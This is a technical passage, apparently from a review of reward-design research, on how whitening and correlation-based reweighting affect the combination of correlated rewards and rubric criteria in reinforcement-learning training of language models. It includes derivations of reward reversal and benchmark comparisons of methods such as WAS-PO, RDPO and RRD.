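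Moskovitz and colleagues tested whether the joint point was more useful by using both sets of values as targets in further training. The joint values gave better results than the separate ones. Targets 10 per cent above or below the joint values also did worse.

The researchers conclude that correlation between the rewards significantly influences proxy points. Their data fit this explanation, but they did not vary the correlation while holding everything else fixed. Even if the rewards were uncorrelated, the peaks could differ if the best level of one reward depends on the level of the other. The joint point is an estimate from a fitted surface, and no single training run reached it. METEOR and intent both compare a reply with the same reference, so both score the final result and neither is a process reward.

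The training method used for this test can limit the effects of double counting without measuring the overlap. It keeps the policy close to the original model while requiring each reward to reach its target. A reward's weight rises when the reward is below its target and falls when it is above, and the weight can become negative. So when a shared component pushes both rewards above their targets, both weights fall. This method achieved higher evaluation scores than PPO with fixed weights, and its results were more stable when training lasted three times as long. However, the designer needs some access to the true quality that the rewards are meant to approximate in order to find the targets.

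## Does whitening the rewards remove the double count?

Whitening makes the rewards uncorrelated before the training program adds them. The chosen weights then apply to the uncorrelated components described earlier, which removes the double count in one sense. However, whitening does not change the balance between two equally weighted rewards, and when the weights differ, it can turn the reward with the smaller weight into a penalty.

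### The steps of the algorithm

Olaleye and colleagues call their method WAS-PO, from the initials of Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization. At each training step, the program takes a batch of $N$ rollouts and does the following:

1. It standardises each reward over the whole batch, which gives rollout $i$ a list of standardised rewards $a_i$.
2. It computes the correlation matrix $C_t$ of the rewards in the batch and updates a running estimate, $\hat S_t = 0.99\,\hat S_{t-1} + 0.01\,C_t$. The first batch provides the starting value.
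3. It computes the inverse square root $\hat S_t^{-1/2}$. For this it finds the directions in which the rewards vary independently (the eigenvectors) and the variance along each one (the eigenvalues), then divides each direction by the square root of its variance. It raises any variance below 0.0001 to that value, to avoid dividing by almost zero.
4. It multiplies $a_i$ by this matrix and adds the resulting components with the designer's weights, $T_i = w^\top \hat S_t^{-1/2} a_i$.
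5. It standardises the totals $T_i$ over the batch and uses them as advantages.

Applying the matrix to the weights instead of the rewards gives the same total. The standardised rewards therefore have effective weights $v = S^{-1/2}w$, which we call the whitened weights. If $w$ gives the outcome reward a weight of 1 and the process reward a weight of 0.5, the process reward's whitened weight is zero at a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, and negative at higher correlations.

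| Correlation | Weight on the outcome reward | Weight on the process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | −0.25 |
| 0.98 | 2.30 | −1.23 |

Suppose two rollouts both have a correct answer and a standardised outcome reward of 0.8. One has sound reasoning and a standardised process reward of 0.6. The other has poor reasoning and a process reward of −1.4. If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.9, the first rollout's total is 0.92 and the second's is 1.41, so training favours the rollout with poor reasoning.

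The last column of the table is also the weight on the part of the process reward that the outcome reward does not predict. In a plain sum, this part keeps its weight of 0.5 at every correlation, and the double count appears as extra weight on the outcome. Whitening instead lowers the weight on the unpredicted part. If the designer meant 0.5 as the value of good reasoning beyond a correct answer, whitening underweights what the process reward was supposed to add.

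### Why the method uses the symmetric form

Infinitely many matrices make a given set of rewards uncorrelated, because uncorrelated components of equal variance stay uncorrelated under any rotation. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) compares five common choices and proves that the symmetric form used here, ZCA-cor, gives the highest total correlation between each whitened variable and its original.

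Whitening based on principal component analysis (PCA) instead packs as much of the common variation as possible into the first few components, which suits data compression. Kessy and colleagues compare the two forms on four measurements of iris flowers. With the symmetric form, the correlation between each component and its own measurement is between 0.68 and 0.96. With the PCA form, it is 0.89 and 0.88 for the first two measurements but only 0.05 and 0.08 for the last two, so a weight intended for either of the last two would apply to a component almost unrelated to it.

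Cholesky whitening keeps one variable unchanged and removes its influence from the others in turn, so the result depends on the order of the variables. The next table shows the results of applying the designer's weights of 1 and 0.5 to the components from each form of whitening, at a correlation of 0.8.

| Form of whitening | Resulting weight on the outcome reward | Resulting weight on the process reward |
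|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1.12 | 0 |
| PCA | 1.32 | −0.26 |
| PCA, with the sign of the second component reversed | −0.26 | 1.32 |
| Cholesky, outcome reward unchanged | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Cholesky, process reward unchanged | 1.67 | −0.83 |

All five totals combine uncorrelated components with weights of 1 and 0.5, and all have the same variance. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, but here it determines which reward the policy has to avoid. The symmetric form does not have this ambiguity and stays close to the original rewards, but its components may not measure what the designer intended.

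### When a reward becomes a penalty

For two rewards, whitening rescales two directions separately. One is the sum of the rewards, in which they rise together, and the other is their difference. Let the weights be $a$ and $b$, with $a \ge b > 0$. We can split them into equal parts and opposite parts:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \frac{a+b}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{a-b}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

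The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix for these two directions are $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$. Whitening divides each part by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the weight on the lighter reward becomes

$$v_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}} - \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

As the correlation approaches 1, the second term grows without limit, because the method magnifies the small differences that remain between the rewards. The weight is negative when the second term is larger than the first. Squaring both terms and rearranging gives

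$$(a-b)^2(1+\rho) > (a+b)^2(1-\rho) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

The correlation threshold for a reversal is 0.8 for weights of 1 and 0.5, 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3, and about 0.2 for weights of 1 and 0.1. A designer who gives an unreliable process reward a small weight out of caution therefore makes a reversal more likely. Negatively correlated rewards never reverse, because the threshold is always positive.

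Olaleye and colleagues, who derived this condition, call the reversal ZCA-Inversion and show that it extends to larger sets of rewards. When two rewards with different weights become near-duplicates, the whitened weights approach a multiple of the heavier reward minus the lighter one, whatever the other rewards are. The algorithm's last step limits the size of the advantages but does not change this direction.

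To summarise the signs of the weights in a single number, they propose an inversion index:

$$\psi = \frac{\max(0,\ -\min_k v_k)}{\max_k v_k}$$

Whitening two rewards can make one of their weights negative. The size of the negative weight divided by the positive weight is 0 if neither whitened weight is negative, and it approaches 1 when two rewards with unequal weights become almost identical. With original weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, this ratio is 0.18.

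### What happens with equal weights

If $a = b$, the opposite part of the weights is zero and both whitened weights are $a/\sqrt{1+\rho}$. Whitening therefore divides the plain sum by a constant, which the final standardisation removes. If each reward is a shared component $s$ plus its own part $u_1$ or $u_2$, the whitened total is

$$\frac{2s + u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}$$

for weights of 1. The shared component still has twice the weight of either separate part, just as in the plain sum.

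*CorrGRPO* makes a similar adjustment to the size of the update. It sums the raw rewards, subtracts the mean for the prompt, and divides by the square root of the sum of all entries in the prompt's correlation matrix. For two rewards, the divisor is $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$. Adding an exact duplicate of the only reward therefore doesn't change the advantages. However, the relative advantages of rollouts within a prompt are the same as in GRPO, so the method can only change how much each prompt counts relative to the others. It still raised the average pass rate on four programming benchmarks by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points over GRPO, depending on the model's size, so better results with correlated rewards don't necessarily come from correcting the rewards' weights.

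Whitening can change the balance when the total contains a third reward. Suppose all three rewards have a weight of 1, two are nearly identical, and the third is unrelated to them. The whitened weights are about 0.71, 0.71 and 1. The two similar rewards then have a combined weight of about 1.41, compared with 2 in the plain sum and 1 if what they measure were counted once. Whitening removes only part of the double count because it turns the pair into two components and gives each a full weight.

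In the earlier example, adding a copy of the correctness score made response Y overtake response X. If we treat those scores as standardised, a weight of 1.41 on correctness puts X ahead again, by 1.75 to 1.67. This lead is smaller than when correctness is counted once, where X leads by 1.5 to 1.3.

### Tool calling with two, three and four rewards

Olaleye and colleagues compared WAS-PO with GRPO and GDPO in the tool-calling setting described earlier, using single-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four rollouts for each of eight prompts per step. The model had to write each call as a JSON object, a standard text format for structured data. The training program combined up to four rewards:

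- Accuracy, with a weight of 1, was 0 without a valid JSON object and 0.1 with the wrong function. With the right function, half of the reward was for the argument names and half for their values.
- Format, with a weight of 0.5, was 1 for a valid JSON object.
- Length, with a weight of 0.3, rose slightly with the number of words.
- Structure, with a weight of 0.2, was 1 for a function name with arguments and 0.5 for a name alone.

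The program gave the last three rewards only when accuracy was above zero. None of them graded intermediate reasoning, so the experiment tests correlated rewards in general rather than an outcome reward combined with a process reward.

The main measure was the average weighted reward over all training steps. The researchers also measured the final models' accuracy on 500 prompts held out of training.

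| Rewards | Runs per method | Measure | GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 7 | Training reward | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
| | 7 | Held-out accuracy | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three | 7 | Training reward | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 |
| | 7 | Held-out accuracy | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four | 3 | Training reward | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 |
| | 2 | Held-out accuracy | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

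With three rewards, WAS-PO earned a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven runs, by 3.8 per cent on average. With four rewards, it earned more in all three runs, by 3.9 per cent. With two rewards, it earned less in all seven runs. A difference in the same direction in all seven runs has a p-value of 0.016, the lowest the test can give for that number of runs.

WAS-PO did not improve held-out accuracy in any setting. With two and three rewards, its differences from GDPO were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.09 and 0.22). With four rewards, it scored 0.03 lower than GDPO in the two runs with recorded scores, and even GRPO did at least as well as GDPO. Olaleye and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend WAS-PO for this purpose. They note that the training figures come from randomly sampled answers, while the held-out figures come from answers generated by choosing the most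 likely token at each step. A method that makes the policy choose its preferred answers more consistently could therefore raise the training figures without raising the held-out ones.

The higher training reward also does not show that whitening enforced the chosen weights, because training reward is measured by applying those weights to the raw rewards, whereas whitening applies different weights. WAS-PO gave the standardised rewards the following weights at the average correlations during training.

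| Rewards | Nominal weights | Whitened weights | Inversion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1, 0.5 | 1.00, 0.17 | 0 |
| Three | 1, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.05, 0.30, −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Four | 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.10, 0.39, −0.06, −0.26 | 0.23 |

With three rewards, the policy lost reward for length beyond what accuracy and format predicted. With four, it likewise lost reward for length and, more strongly, for structure. Even so, every raw reward averaged higher under WAS-PO than under GDPO in the four-reward runs. About two thirds of the weighted gain came from the three gated rewards, because 87.1 per cent of rollouts had accuracy above zero under WAS-PO, compared with 83.3 per cent under GDPO.

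### Whitening or batch normalisation?

WAS-PO differs from GDPO in two ways. It whitens the rewards, and it standardises them over the whole batch, while GDPO compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt. When rewards are standardised over the batch, rollouts for easy prompts tend to have positive advantages, and a prompt can affect the update even if all its rollouts have the same rewards.

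A control kept batch normalisation but left out whitening, to separate the effects of the two changes. In three runs with two rewards, its average training reward was 0.965, compared with 0.972 for WAS-PO and 0.986 for GDPO in the same runs. The control did slightly worse than WAS-PO, which suggests that batch normalisation caused WAS-PO to score lower than GDPO. The evidence is weak, because repeating a run with the same random seed can change the result by about 0.006.

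The researchers also tried shorter memories for the running estimate, 8 and 16 rollouts per prompt, and a statistical correction that pulls estimated correlations towards zero, but none of these closed the gap with GDPO. In an earlier mathematics experiment, a faulty format check always returned zero, so WAS-PO had nothing to whiten and was identical to the control. It trailed GDPO by only 0.004 there, so batch normalisation does not always have much effect.

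There was no such control with three or four rewards, the only settings in which WAS-PO earned more than GDPO. Whitening raised the ratio of accuracy weight to format weight from 2 to about 3.6 with three rewards and 2.8 with four, which may explain the gain. But batch normalisation could also explain it. If all four rollouts for a prompt contain a valid call, GDPO magnifies their small differences in length, while batch normalisation keeps them small. Olaleye and colleagues suggest comparing WAS-PO with a batch-normalised sum that uses the whitened weights as fixed numbers, which would show whether the weights alone account for the gain.

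### The mathematics run that reversed the format reward

The same researchers observed a reversal when they trained the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The accuracy reward had a weight of 1 and the format reward a weight of 0.3. The format reward went to correct answers that the model introduced with a set phrase or put in a box. At step 10 the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, far above the threshold of 0.55, and the weights after whitening were 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format. A correct answer without the required format therefore had a higher advantage than one with it.

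| Method and reward | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAS-PO, accuracy | 0.675 | 0.697 | 0.806 |
| WAS-PO, format | 0.666 | 0.277 | 0.132 |
| GDPO, accuracy | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| GDPO, format | 0.675 | 0.775 | 0.863 |

The format reward, averaged over three runs, fell from 0.67 to 0.13, although both rewards measured what the designer intended. The policy could drop the format without losing the reward for a correct answer, because the answer checker accepted the last number in the response when it found no box. Accuracy kept rising, but more slowly than under GDPO. The average weighted training reward was 0.821, compared with 1.049 for GDPO and 1.050 for GRPO.

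The running estimate prolonged the reversal. As the policy dropped the format, the actual correlation fell to about 0.41 at step 50, but the estimate still included the high values from earlier batches. Starting from 0.98, the estimate could not fall below the threshold before step 58 unless the new batches had negative correlations. By step 500, the actual correlation was about 0.19, so the estimate should have been well below the threshold and the weight on format should have been positive again, but the policy still had not relearned the format.

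A near-duplicate reward does not always cause this kind of collapse. In the tool-calling runs with three and four rewards, the estimated correlation between format and length reached 1.000. If all the pairwise correlations had been at their highest recorded values at the same time, the inversion index would have been 1.01 with three rewards and 0.82 with four, above the 0.69 in the mathematics run. Yet neither setting collapsed, because the length reward varied so little among valid calls that the policy could gain almost nothing by avoiding it. The harm from a reversal thus depends on how easily the policy can give up the reward, which neither the correlations nor the index measures.

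### Whitening in a larger training mixture

Bai and colleagues, a team at the Chinese company Meituan, use whitening in a method called Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO). They trained one model on four kinds of task at once, each with its own rewards:

| Task | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correct answer, length |
| Programming | Correct program, length |
| Following instructions | Rule-based check of the instructions, rubric |
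| General writing | Length, rubric, score from a reward model |

RDPO first replaces GDPO's standardisation with quantile normalisation. For each prompt and reward, it sorts the rollouts by score and compresses the gaps between neighbouring scores with a logarithm:

$$\text{gap}_j = \log\left(1 + \frac{r_{j+1}-r_j}{\beta\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the interquartile range of the reward over the batch (the spread of its middle half), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the compression. RDPO then spaces the rollouts between 0 and 1 in proportion to these compressed gaps and converts the positions to values on a normal distribution. For scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 with $\beta\sigma = 0.1$, compression reduces the largest gap from 75 to 58 per cent of the total. An outlier has less influence on the update, but the method still distinguishes small gaps from large ones.

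The second stage whitens the normalised rewards, separately for each task because most pairs of rewards never occur together. It uses a running estimate of the rewards' covariance and begins after five training steps. RDPO then adds the components with equal weights and standardises the totals over all tasks. The average correlation between rewards was lower under RDPO than under GDPO, as expected, because whitening is designed to lower it.

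Three of the four sets are pairs with equal weights. If both rewards in a pair have the same variance, whitening only divides their sum by $\sqrt{1+\rho}$, so it cannot change how the method ranks two answers to the same mathematics problem. It can still change the balance between tasks. With a correlation of 0.6 in programming and −0.2 in mathematics, the plain sums would have standard deviations of 1.79 and 1.26, so programming would influence the update more. After whitening, both standard deviations would be 1.41, and that of the writing task, which has three rewards, would be 1.73.

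Whitening can also give two rewards unequal weights when their variances differ, because RDPO uses covariances rather than correlations. Variances can differ even after quantile normalisation. For example, if every rollout for a prompt is correct, the correctness reward doesn't vary, but the length reward may. With standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, whitening changes equal weights to 0.37 and 1.10, respectively, on the standardised rewards. At a correlation of 0.9, the weight on the more variable reward becomes negative once its standard deviation is more than about 2.2 times the other's. Bai and colleagues report the correlations but not the variances, so we can't tell how much this mattered in their runs.

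For the writing task, whitening can change the balance even when all variances are equal. Suppose the designer gives all three rewards a weight of 1, and the reward model's score has a correlation of 0.6 with both the rubric and length, which are uncorrelated with each other. Whitening then lowers the score's weight to 0.36 and leaves the other two at about 1. If both correlations were above two thirds, the score's weight would be negative, and the policy would lose reward for a higher reward-model score.

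### RDPO's results

The researchers tested each stage separately on a smaller model. The table shows scores on tests of instruction following, mathematics, open-ended prompts and programming.

| Benchmark | GDPO | Whitening only | Quantile normalisation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 78.56 | 81.33 | 81.70 | 83.55 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 58.54 | 60.31 | 59.69 | 60.42 |
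| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 14.00 | 13.80 | 12.30 | 14.40 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 24.00 | 25.20 | 27.50 | 21.50 |
| FullStackBench (programming) | 55.87 | 56.70 | 56.19 | 56.91 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 83.54 | 84.15 | 85.37 | 85.37 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 77.25 | 77.25 | 77.78 | 78.51 |

Adding whitening to GDPO raised five scores, left one unchanged and lowered one slightly. Adding it after quantile normalisation also raised five scores, but lowered the creative writing score by 6 points, to the lowest result in the table. The model had scored 30.10 on creative writing before this training.

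This is the most direct evidence that whitening can improve held-out results, but there is only one figure for each version and no measure of variation between runs. The gain on HumanEval+ from whitening alone is one more solved problem out of 164. The gains on instructions, mathematics and programming are hard to attribute to a corrected double count, because each of those tasks has an equally weighted pair of rewards. They could come from the new balance between tasks, unequal variances, what the model learned from the writing task, or chance.

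Bai and colleagues then trained LongCat-Flash, Meituan's large language model, with the full method. RDPO scored higher than GRPO on 12 of 14 benchmarks. The largest differences were on Arena-Hard's hard prompts (76.1 per cent against 65.8) and creative prompts (89.0 per cent against 82.5). The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 89.46 to 90.39 per cent. GRPO did better on FullStackBench and on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge.

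The comparison at this scale does not include GDPO or RDPO without whitening. GRPO adds raw rewards, so RDPO's lead over it could come from putting the rewards on a common scale, from quantile normalisation or from whitening. The creative writing results also differ from those for the smaller model, where RDPO did worse than both GRPO and GDPO.

### Estimating the correlations

The program must estimate the correlation matrix from a limited number of rollouts, and whitening can magnify the errors. Suppose the outcome reward has a weight of 1 and the process reward a weight of 0.5. Estimating their correlation as 0.50 instead of 0.45 lowers the whitened weight on the process reward by 0.03. Estimating it as 0.95 instead of 0.90 lowers that weight by 0.33.

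Olaleye and colleagues derived an upper bound for the expected squared error in the whitened weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert(\hat S^{-1/2}-S^{-1/2})\,w\big\rVert^2 \le \frac{c\,K^2\lVert w\rVert^2}{4\lambda^3(N-1)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of rewards, $N$ is the number of rollouts, and $c$ describes how noisy the estimated correlations are. The bound requires every eigenvalue of both the true and the estimated matrix to be at least $\lambda$. For two rewards with positive correlation $\rho$, the smallest eigenvalue of the true matrix is $1-\rho$. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers this eigenvalue from 0.5 to 0.1, which makes the bound 125 times as large. The guarantee is therefore weakest for near-duplicate rewards, which seem to need correction most.

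The next table compares the bound with the size of the correction, which is the squared distance between the nominal and whitened weights. It uses the average correlations from the tool-calling runs, 32 rollouts per batch, and $c = 4$, a value the researchers did not check for their rewards.

| Rewards | Size of the correction | Bound for a single batch | Bound for the running estimate at step 100 | Long-run bound |
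|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.11 | 3.6 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Three | 0.25 | 51.7 | 7.3 | 0.26 |
| Four | 0.36 | 94.6 | 13.3 | 0.48 |

For much of the training, the bound allows an error as large as the correction itself. With three and four rewards, the estimated matrix was sometimes almost singular, meaning that some rewards were nearly exact combinations of the others, and the bound does not apply at those times.

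The actual error can be much smaller than the bound. For normally distributed rewards, the variance of an estimated correlation is about $(1-\rho^2)^2/N$, so the estimate becomes more precise as the correlation rises. In the example with weights of 1 and 0.5 and 32 independent rollouts, the standard error of the process reward's weight is therefore about 0.07 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.14 at 0.9 and 0.31 at 0.98. It grows far more slowly than the bound does.

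Whitening can be less stable when rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose 20 of 32 rollouts are correct and all 20 have the right format, which makes the gated format reward identical to accuracy. With weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, and the lower limit on the eigenvalues, the whitened weights are 35.5 and −34.5. If one of the 20 had the wrong format, the estimated correlation between the two rewards would be 0.94 and the whitened weights would be 1.86 and −0.92. The ratio of the format weight to the accuracy weight would change from −0.97 to −0.50.

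A running average reduces such jumps, but with the memory used in WAS-PO, the first batch still makes up 37 per cent of the estimate at step 100. With a shorter memory, the estimate would adjust faster to changes in the policy but would be noisier. RDPO starts whitening only after five steps, which keeps the first updates from depending on a single batch, but five steps are too few for a precise estimate.

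### Safeguards against reversal

Few of the proposed safeguards have experimental support:

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Set a lower limit for the eigenvalues | Used in every WAS-PO run, including the one that collapsed |
| Pull estimated correlations towards zero | Tested only in tool calling with two rewards |
| Record the whitened weights and the inversion index during training | Untested as a warning |
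| Replace negative whitened weights with zero | Untested |
| Stop whitening when the average of a reversed reward keeps falling | Untested |
| Measure the correlations for a few dozen steps before choosing a method | Untested |

The lower limit keeps the weights from growing without bound but hardly ever prevents a reversal. For two rewards, it does so only if the correlation is above 0.9999 and the larger weight is less than 1.5 per cent above the smaller one. Pulling the correlations towards zero prevents reversals more effectively. In the two-reward runs, it lowered the highest correlation estimate from 0.87 to 0.37, which changes the weight on format from −0.14 to 0.33. The average training reward was about the same as with ordinary WAS-PO (0.968 and 0.970). These runs do not test whether the correction prevents a collapse, because ordinary WAS-PO did not collapse in them either.

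Replacing negative weights with zero would stop the program from penalising good scores. At a correlation of 0.9, however, the policy would then train on the outcome reward alone, and a designer could do that more simply by leaving out the process reward. Waiting for the average of a reversed reward to fall means acting only after some damage. In the mathematics run, the format reward fell by more than half between steps 10 and 50.

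Olaleye and colleagues give no inversion index threshold for intervening, because the index was lower in the run that collapsed than in the worst cases they constructed from the runs that didn't collapse. They advise merging near-duplicate rewards or leaving them out of the whitening. They also warn against whitening a safety reward unless the program prevents its weight from becoming negative, since a lightly weighted safety reward that closely follows a helpfulness reward could reverse as the format reward did.

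## Can overlapping criteria be merged or given less weight?

Rubrics often contain the same overlap as a sum of outcome and process rewards, because developers list criteria for the answer alongside criteria for the reasoning. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) compare two answers to a question about longer hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative but makes a recommendation, which satisfies three overlapping criteria, so it scores higher when all criteria have equal weight.

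Suppose the rubric also has one criterion for benefits and one for drawbacks. Answer A meets only these two, and answer B meets only the three about the recommendation, so B wins 3 to 2. If the designer merges the three overlapping criteria into one, A wins 2 to 1.

Merging works well when criteria mean the same thing, but it is riskier when they only partly overlap, because a merged criterion no longer shows which part a response got wrong. In the consulting benchmark described earlier, Asthana and colleagues found that each of the five correlated criteria added distinct information about which responses to accept. Several research groups therefore keep all the criteria and lower the weights of those that overlap.

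### Formulas for lower weights

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, train a model to answer medical questions and score correctness in three ways. An outcome reward model judges whole answers, a fact-checking agent tests individual claims against retrieved evidence, and a process reward model looks for passages where the answering model's confidence drops. They call these checks orthogonal, but all three measure correctness, so their scores could easily be correlated. Their weighting scheme includes a factor that divides each reward's weight by one plus the sum of its absolute correlations with the others:

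$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}|\rho_{jk}|}$$

In an example with three criteria, each has a nominal weight of 1, the first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The first two each get a weight of 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53 and the third keeps its weight of 1, so the pair counts about as much as the third criterion alone. Three identical criteria would each get a weight of 1/3, which removes the double counting entirely, as merging them would.

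Like the efficiency measure of Bai and colleagues, this formula does not depend on the sign of the correlation. If the first two criteria are thoroughness and brevity, with a correlation of −0.9, their weights also fall to 0.53. This leaves even less reward for the rare response that is both thorough and brief.

The same flaw appears if we estimate the correlations from answers A and B alone. Every correlation is then either 1 or −1, so the formula divides all five weights by 5, and B still wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With a larger sample in which benefits, drawbacks and recommendations were unrelated, A would win by 2 to 1.

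Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, keep the sign. They use a rule that Diakoulaki and colleagues published in 1995, which multiplies a criterion's variation by its non-redundancy:

$$d_k = \sigma_k \sum_{j\neq k}(1-\rho_{jk})$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the criterion's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, among the rollouts for one prompt. A criterion that every rollout meets equally well gets no weight. A correlation of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum, while a correlation of −0.9 adds 1.9, so a criterion that conflicts with others gains weight.

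Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, use whitening in a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). They give each whitened component a weight of 1, so the weights on the original criteria are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The table applies all three formulas to the three criteria above, assuming equal variances and scaling the weights so that the third criterion always has a weight of 1. The spread is the standard deviation of what the pair adds to the total. The third criterion's own spread is 1.

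| Formula | Weights at a correlation of 0.9 | Spread of the pair | Weights at −0.9 | Spread of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1 | 1.95 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.45 |
| Division by absolute correlations | 0.53, 0.53, 1 | 1.03 | 0.53, 0.53, 1 | 0.24 |
| Variation and non-redundancy | 0.55, 0.55, 1 | 1.07 | 1.45, 1.45, 1 | 0.65 |
| Whitening | 0.73, 0.73, 1 | 1.41 | 3.16, 3.16, 1 | 1.41 |

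The non-redundancy formula works less well in longer rubrics. If a rubric has two identical criteria and one unrelated criterion, the identical pair counts as one criterion. The pair counts as 1.5 criteria in a rubric of five and 1.78 in a rubric of ten, because the formula sums over every other criterion and the copy makes only one term zero.

All three formulas also give more weight to a criterion that is unlike the rest, whether or not it is useful. The correlations among the five consulting criteria average about 0.6. If a designer added a sixth criterion whose scores were pure noise, dividing by absolute correlations would give it 3.4 times the weight of each of the others.

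### Do the new weights help?

Xu and colleagues combine the correlation factor with two others, which respond to task difficulty and safety risks. Results for their full method therefore can't show how much the correlation factor contributes.

In a closer comparison, Shen, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,560 prompts, each with three to five criteria. For each criterion, a judge compared every pair of the eight rollouts, and each rollout's score was its share of wins. The program combined the weights from the formula with importance weights written for the rubric. The table shows the average over four benchmarks of open-ended tasks.

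| Source of the weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| Importance weights only | 60.24 |
| Entropy, which measures variation but not correlation | 61.46 |
| Principal components of the scores | 62.16 |
| Variation and non-redundancy | 63.02 |

The 1.6-point gap between the entropy weights and the non-redundancy weights is the best available estimate of what the correlations add, but it is rough because entropy also measures variation differently. Eight rollouts are also few for estimating a correlation, with a standard error of about 0.38 when two criteria are unrelated. The same model judged both the training rollouts and the benchmark answers, so a policy that had only learned what that model scores highly would also have done well.

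This experiment computed the final reward by comparing each rollout's distances from the best and worst scores in its group, rather than by taking a weighted sum. A distance is the square root of a sum of squares, so adding an exact copy of a criterion multiplies its contribution by 1.41 instead of 2. Halving both weights leaves the pair with only 0.71 times the influence of a single criterion, so the formula can overcorrect.

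RRD assigns weights at the end of a longer procedure. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, proposes criteria, and then splits any criterion that more than two of the responses meet. It discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones and those that rank a weaker model's answers above a stronger model's. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, this raised the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20. Shen, Qiu and colleagues then measured how often a judge picked the better answer on JudgeBench and on PPE, a collection of human preferences.

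| Judge and test | No rubric | Equal weights | Weights from a language model | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1, PPE | 66.9% | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

Whitened weights did best in every row, but most of the improvement with GPT-4o came from the rubric itself. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs in this test, so the 0.9-point lead of whitened weights over weights from a language model, with GPT-4o, is about three pairs. The lead on PPE is more reliable because PPE has about 10,200 pairs.

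Yang, Pan and colleagues tested RRD's weights on other rubrics, using the same criteria and verdicts for every method. RRD's weights beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, raising average accuracy from 73.0 to 74.7 per cent. However, a method in which a language model sorts criteria into a few levels of importance reached 74.5 per cent without using correlations.

Their own method reached 75.7 per cent, also without correlations. A language model judges which of two criteria matters more, for every pair and in both orders, and the method calculates weights that fit these judgements as closely as possible. The researchers chose two of its settings separately for each benchmark, which may have improved the result. The method does not merge overlapping criteria. Criteria rated equally important get the same weight, so three copies still count three times. In the example with answers A and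 B, the method would help only if the language model rated the recommendation less important than the benefits and drawbacks. If the recommendation criteria got half the weight, A would win by 4 to 3.

The same researchers trained three Qwen models with these rubrics as rewards and evaluated each on five measures. RRD's weights did better than equal weights in 13 of the 15 cases, and the importance weights from pairwise comparisons did better than RRD's in all 15.

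*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from RRD's weighting. The study used 1,500 examples from two benchmarks with criteria written by experts, and changed only how the program combined a judge's verdicts on the criteria. RRD's weights lowered accuracy from 73.20 to 72.20 per cent with one judge (about 15 fewer correct choices) and raised it from 73.00 to 73.27 per cent with another (about 4 more).

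This result conflicts less with the others than it seems to. Its baseline was importance scores from 1 to 5, assigned by a language model, rather than equal weights. Yang, Pan and colleagues also found that RRD's weights were about as accurate as levels of importance. Both results suggest that correcting for correlation improves on equal weights but adds little when the weights already reflect importance. The expert criteria may also overlap less than criteria written by a language model.

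Qian and colleagues tested how well the weights pick the better of two finished answers, not how they affect training. In training, a policy can learn to produce whatever an overlap rewards too much, so a flaw that rarely changes a ranking at first may matter more later. The 15 comparisons by Yang, Pan and colleagues are more relevant to the effect on training.

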